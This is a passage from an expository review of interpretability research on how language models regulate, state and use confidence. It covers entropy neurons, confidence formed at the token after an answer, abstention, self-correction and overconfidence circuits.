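| With the neuron | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.58 |

The first token is still the more probable one, but its probability is lower. The neuron lowers it by turning the final vector towards directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Normalisation preserves that change of direction, so the neuron can affect confidence even though, as explained earlier, the vector's length can't convey it.

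To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in GPT-2 Small twice, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, ablation changed the loss by about the same amount both times. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a large part of the effect. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

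Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ran a stricter test by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in each normalisation layer with a constant and fine-tuned the model to adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered predictive entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, ablating the same neurons had no measurable effect on entropy or loss.

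The version without normalisation was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues say the loss of working entropy neurons can't fully explain this. When they ablated these neurons in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had normalisation, its entropy matched that of the version without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%. They also report that the neurons behaved differently in GPT-2 XL, though their account of the direction of the effect is inconsistent.

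Lowering confidence can be useful because confident mistakes produce a high loss in training. In the two-token example, the neuron raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 if the first token is correct, and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.31 if the second is. It therefore reduces the average loss whenever the first token is wrong more than 19% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues found this hedging in repeated text, where entropy neurons reduced the model's confidence that a sequence would continue as it had before.

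"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" identifies "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words in the language. A model tends to rely on those frequencies when it has little other information.

Both kinds of neuron adjust a transformer's predictive entropy, but they act on the next token rather than on the answer as a whole.

### Confidence stored at the token after the answer

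A model can also state in words how confident it is in a whole answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), traces how a model arrives at this rating, mainly using the company's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a line break, an instruction to choose one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon. The model then gave its rating.

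The model might compute its confidence at the colon by attending to the question and answer, or it might form an estimate as soon as the answer ends and retrieve it later. Examining the hidden state at the line-break token can distinguish these possibilities. Attention only runs backwards, so that state can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt.

**Steering.** Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflected a difference in confidence rather than in correctness. At the line break, adding the vector raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting the vector lowered it, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the tokens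 just after the line break and just before the answer.

Replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages lowered the model's confidence to the lowest class. Patching the line-break token's original hidden state back in at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same for the next token recovered none. Ablating the line-break token's state partly disrupted the confidence ratings.

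The line-break token might hold only a summary of the answer, which later layers evaluate. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the token's hidden state with one from a different question. High-confidence answers got lower ratings when given states from low-confidence answers, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence answers. They also swapped states between answers with similar ratings to control for general disruption. The increase is stronger evidence against the summary explanation than the decrease, because a summary of another answer wouldn't fit the question and should have lowered the rating.

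**Attention blocking.** The researchers used a shorter prompt, which asked for a rating from 0 to 9, to trace how information moves between tokens. They blocked one attention connection at a time across 12 neighbouring layers and counted how often the rating changed.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the colon | about 10% | no clear peak |
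| From the token after the line break to the colon (control) | about 10% | no clear peak |
| From the line break to the colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22–28 |

The colon doesn't seem to need direct access to the question or answer, since blocking that access changed no more ratings than the control did. The order of the layers also fits information moving from the answer to the line-break token and then to the colon. But every block left most ratings unchanged, so the model must have other routes. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct connection from the line break to the colon had no effect, but blocking every later token's access to the line break changed 20% of ratings. This suggests that the information can travel through the tokens in between.

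The main patterns also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and with other prompts and datasets. Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at its line-break token, but ablating that token had no effect. Nearly the same information was available at the end of the written reasoning, so the model probably didn't need the copy at the line break.

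Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms its confidence automatically while it answers. Their experiments fully support only a slightly narrower claim, that confidence forms before the request for a rating appears. The prompt began by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given earlier, which alone might have led it to evaluate the answer.

### More than the probability of the answer

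The simplest source for a confidence rating would be the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarised these in six measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

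The paper also gives an $R^2$ of about 0.75 for the same token, because it ran two different regressions:

| | Inputs | Penalty on large coefficients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regression | Hidden state at layer 40 and the six measures | Fixed at 1.0 | 0.38 more than the six measures alone |
| Second regression | Hidden state only | Tuned | About 0.75 in total |

The 0.38 is therefore a gain on top of 0.10, for a total of about 0.48. The remaining gap probably comes from the penalty. A hidden state in this model has 5,376 entries and the data contained only 3,000 examples, so a weak penalty leads to overfitting and lowers the score on held-out data. A regression on six inputs is much less prone to overfitting. If the penalty does explain the gap, the first regression understates how much the hidden state adds.

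Stated confidence thus depends on more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but it predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability. The $R^2$ measures how well the hidden state predicts the rating, not whether the rating is right. For example, if a model gave higher ratings to answers about famous people, this could make its ratings less accurate, but the hidden state could still predict them perfectly.

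Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from neuroscience. In a "first-order" account, confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer. In a "second-order" account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer afterwards. Steering failed just before the answer but worked just after it, which supports the second-order account. The regressions are weaker evidence because the six measures cover only the tokens the model chose, and not how it distributed probability among the alternatives, which could also affect its confidence.

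### Deciding whether to answer

A model that uses its confidence should decline questions when its confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers first asked GPT-4o to answer every question and recorded the probability of its choice, recalibrated using separate questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry.

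GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these decisions much better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or the availability of relevant information did. The fitted curve is approximately

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\left(\frac{0.77 - c}{0.20}\right)$$

where $c$ is the first-round confidence. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer and to abstain. The transition was gradual, however. According to the formula, it would abstain 73% of the time at a confidence of 57%, and still 27% of the time at a confidence of 97%.

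GPT-4o used its confidence poorly when deciding which questions to answer. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the 43.4% of questions it answered when it could decline. Its first-round confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. That AUROC implies that the model would have been at least 81% accurate if it had kept its first-round answers and answered only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident.

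These results are correlational because GPT-4o's hidden states aren't public, so Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B instead. They built the steering vector from correct answers, contrasting cases where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with cases where the two were close in probability. On 500 new questions, the model abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

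A vector built this way might encode a general preference for abstaining rather than confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of confidence includes the probability of option 5, the option to abstain, and the model abstains exactly when that option is the most probable. A vector that only made option 5 less probable would therefore also appear to affect the decision by changing confidence.

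The accuracy figures raise the same doubt. As steering moved from low to high confidence, the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering didn't change its answers to the questions it was already answering, it got about 51% of the additional ones right, so the questions it had been declining were only slightly harder for it than the ones it had been answering.

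Another experiment told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, such as 70%. Both the threshold and the model's first-round confidence strongly predicted abstention. Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

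Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analysed, even after accounting for the answer's probability. This fits the finding that the two measures draw on partly different information.

### Catching and correcting errors

The hidden state at the line break also affects whether a model detects its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and stated its confidence. It was then shown each answer again, judged whether the answer was correct and gave a second one.

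Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its stated confidence predicted which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.74), while the log-probability of the answer did no better than chance (0.48).

A first-order system can have good reason to doubt the answer it chose, because the most probable of several answers might have a probability of only 0.3. Kumaran and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that such a system couldn't detect its own errors at all because it always chooses the answer it finds most probable. The measured AUROCs are better evidence for a separate evaluation than this argument is.

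A probe on the hidden state at the line break predicted the model's later verdicts on its own answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986. This score doesn't measure how well the probe predicts whether the answers are correct. The hidden state can't already contain the verdict itself, because the request to check the answer comes later in the prompt.

Patching suggests that the line-break state affects the model's verdict on an answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured error detection with $d'$, which is zero when a model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Hiding the answer lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the line-break state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, 74% of the way back. The hidden states of several later tokens also predicted the verdict, but restoring them had no effect.

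Ablating the line-break state alone made almost no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal. Ablating that token at layer 27 left a $d'$ of 0.82, and ablating both tokens reduced it to 0.31. The line-break state is therefore enough to restore most error detection, but it isn't necessary as long as the copy in the last answer token is intact.

**Correcting the answer.** The second round of answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Only about a third of the changed answers were correct, and neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which ones. The probe did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.61 on 856 changed answers, and its AUROC with Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.77.

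Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden state reflects whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The evidence from Gemma's own mistakes is modest. The probe did much better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, but that task is easier. After rejecting a planted answer, the model can give the answer it would have given anyway, so the probe mainly has to predict whether that answer is correct.

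### Components that inflate stated confidence

A model that uses its confidence can still overstate it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that raise their stated confidence. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. To measure confidence without generating a rating, the researchers subtracted the average logit of low ratings, such as 10 and 20, from the average logit of high ratings, such as 80 and 90.

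They used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained the model's own wrong answer and the other contained the correct answer. They kept the pairs where the model was confident in its wrong answer and much less confident in the correct one. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in confidence.

The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. They were feed-forward networks in Qwen, and a mix of feed-forward networks and attention heads in Llama. In each model, at least 80% of the top ten components were the same across datasets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, reduced the confidence measure by 74% to 79% on the two datasets tested.

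Zhao and colleagues next steered the top ten components away from high confidence by subtracting a fraction of the overconfidence vector. This fraction is the steering strength in the table, which gives results for PopQA, a set of factual questions. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
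| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

Stronger steering gave Llama a nearly perfect ECE but a worse Brier score. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger steering probably made the ratings less informative. Improvements were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where ECE fell by at most 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

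Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components add a default bias towards high confidence. In further tests, the components responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. They overlapped little with the components that retrieve facts, which were spread over earlier layers.

But the way they selected cases allows another explanation. A model that holds a false belief should be confident in its wrong answer and doubtful about the correct one, so the components might accurately reflect mistaken confidence rather than inflate it. If the components add a constant bias, they should also raise confidence in answers that the model treats as doubtful.

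The components act at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. In Gemma, the confidence estimate forms earlier, at the line break after the answer. A model could therefore form a reasonable estimate and then overstate it in its rating. Testing this would require making both kinds of edit in the same model, to see whether removing the late components changes only the stated rating or also the decisions to abstain and to reject an answer.
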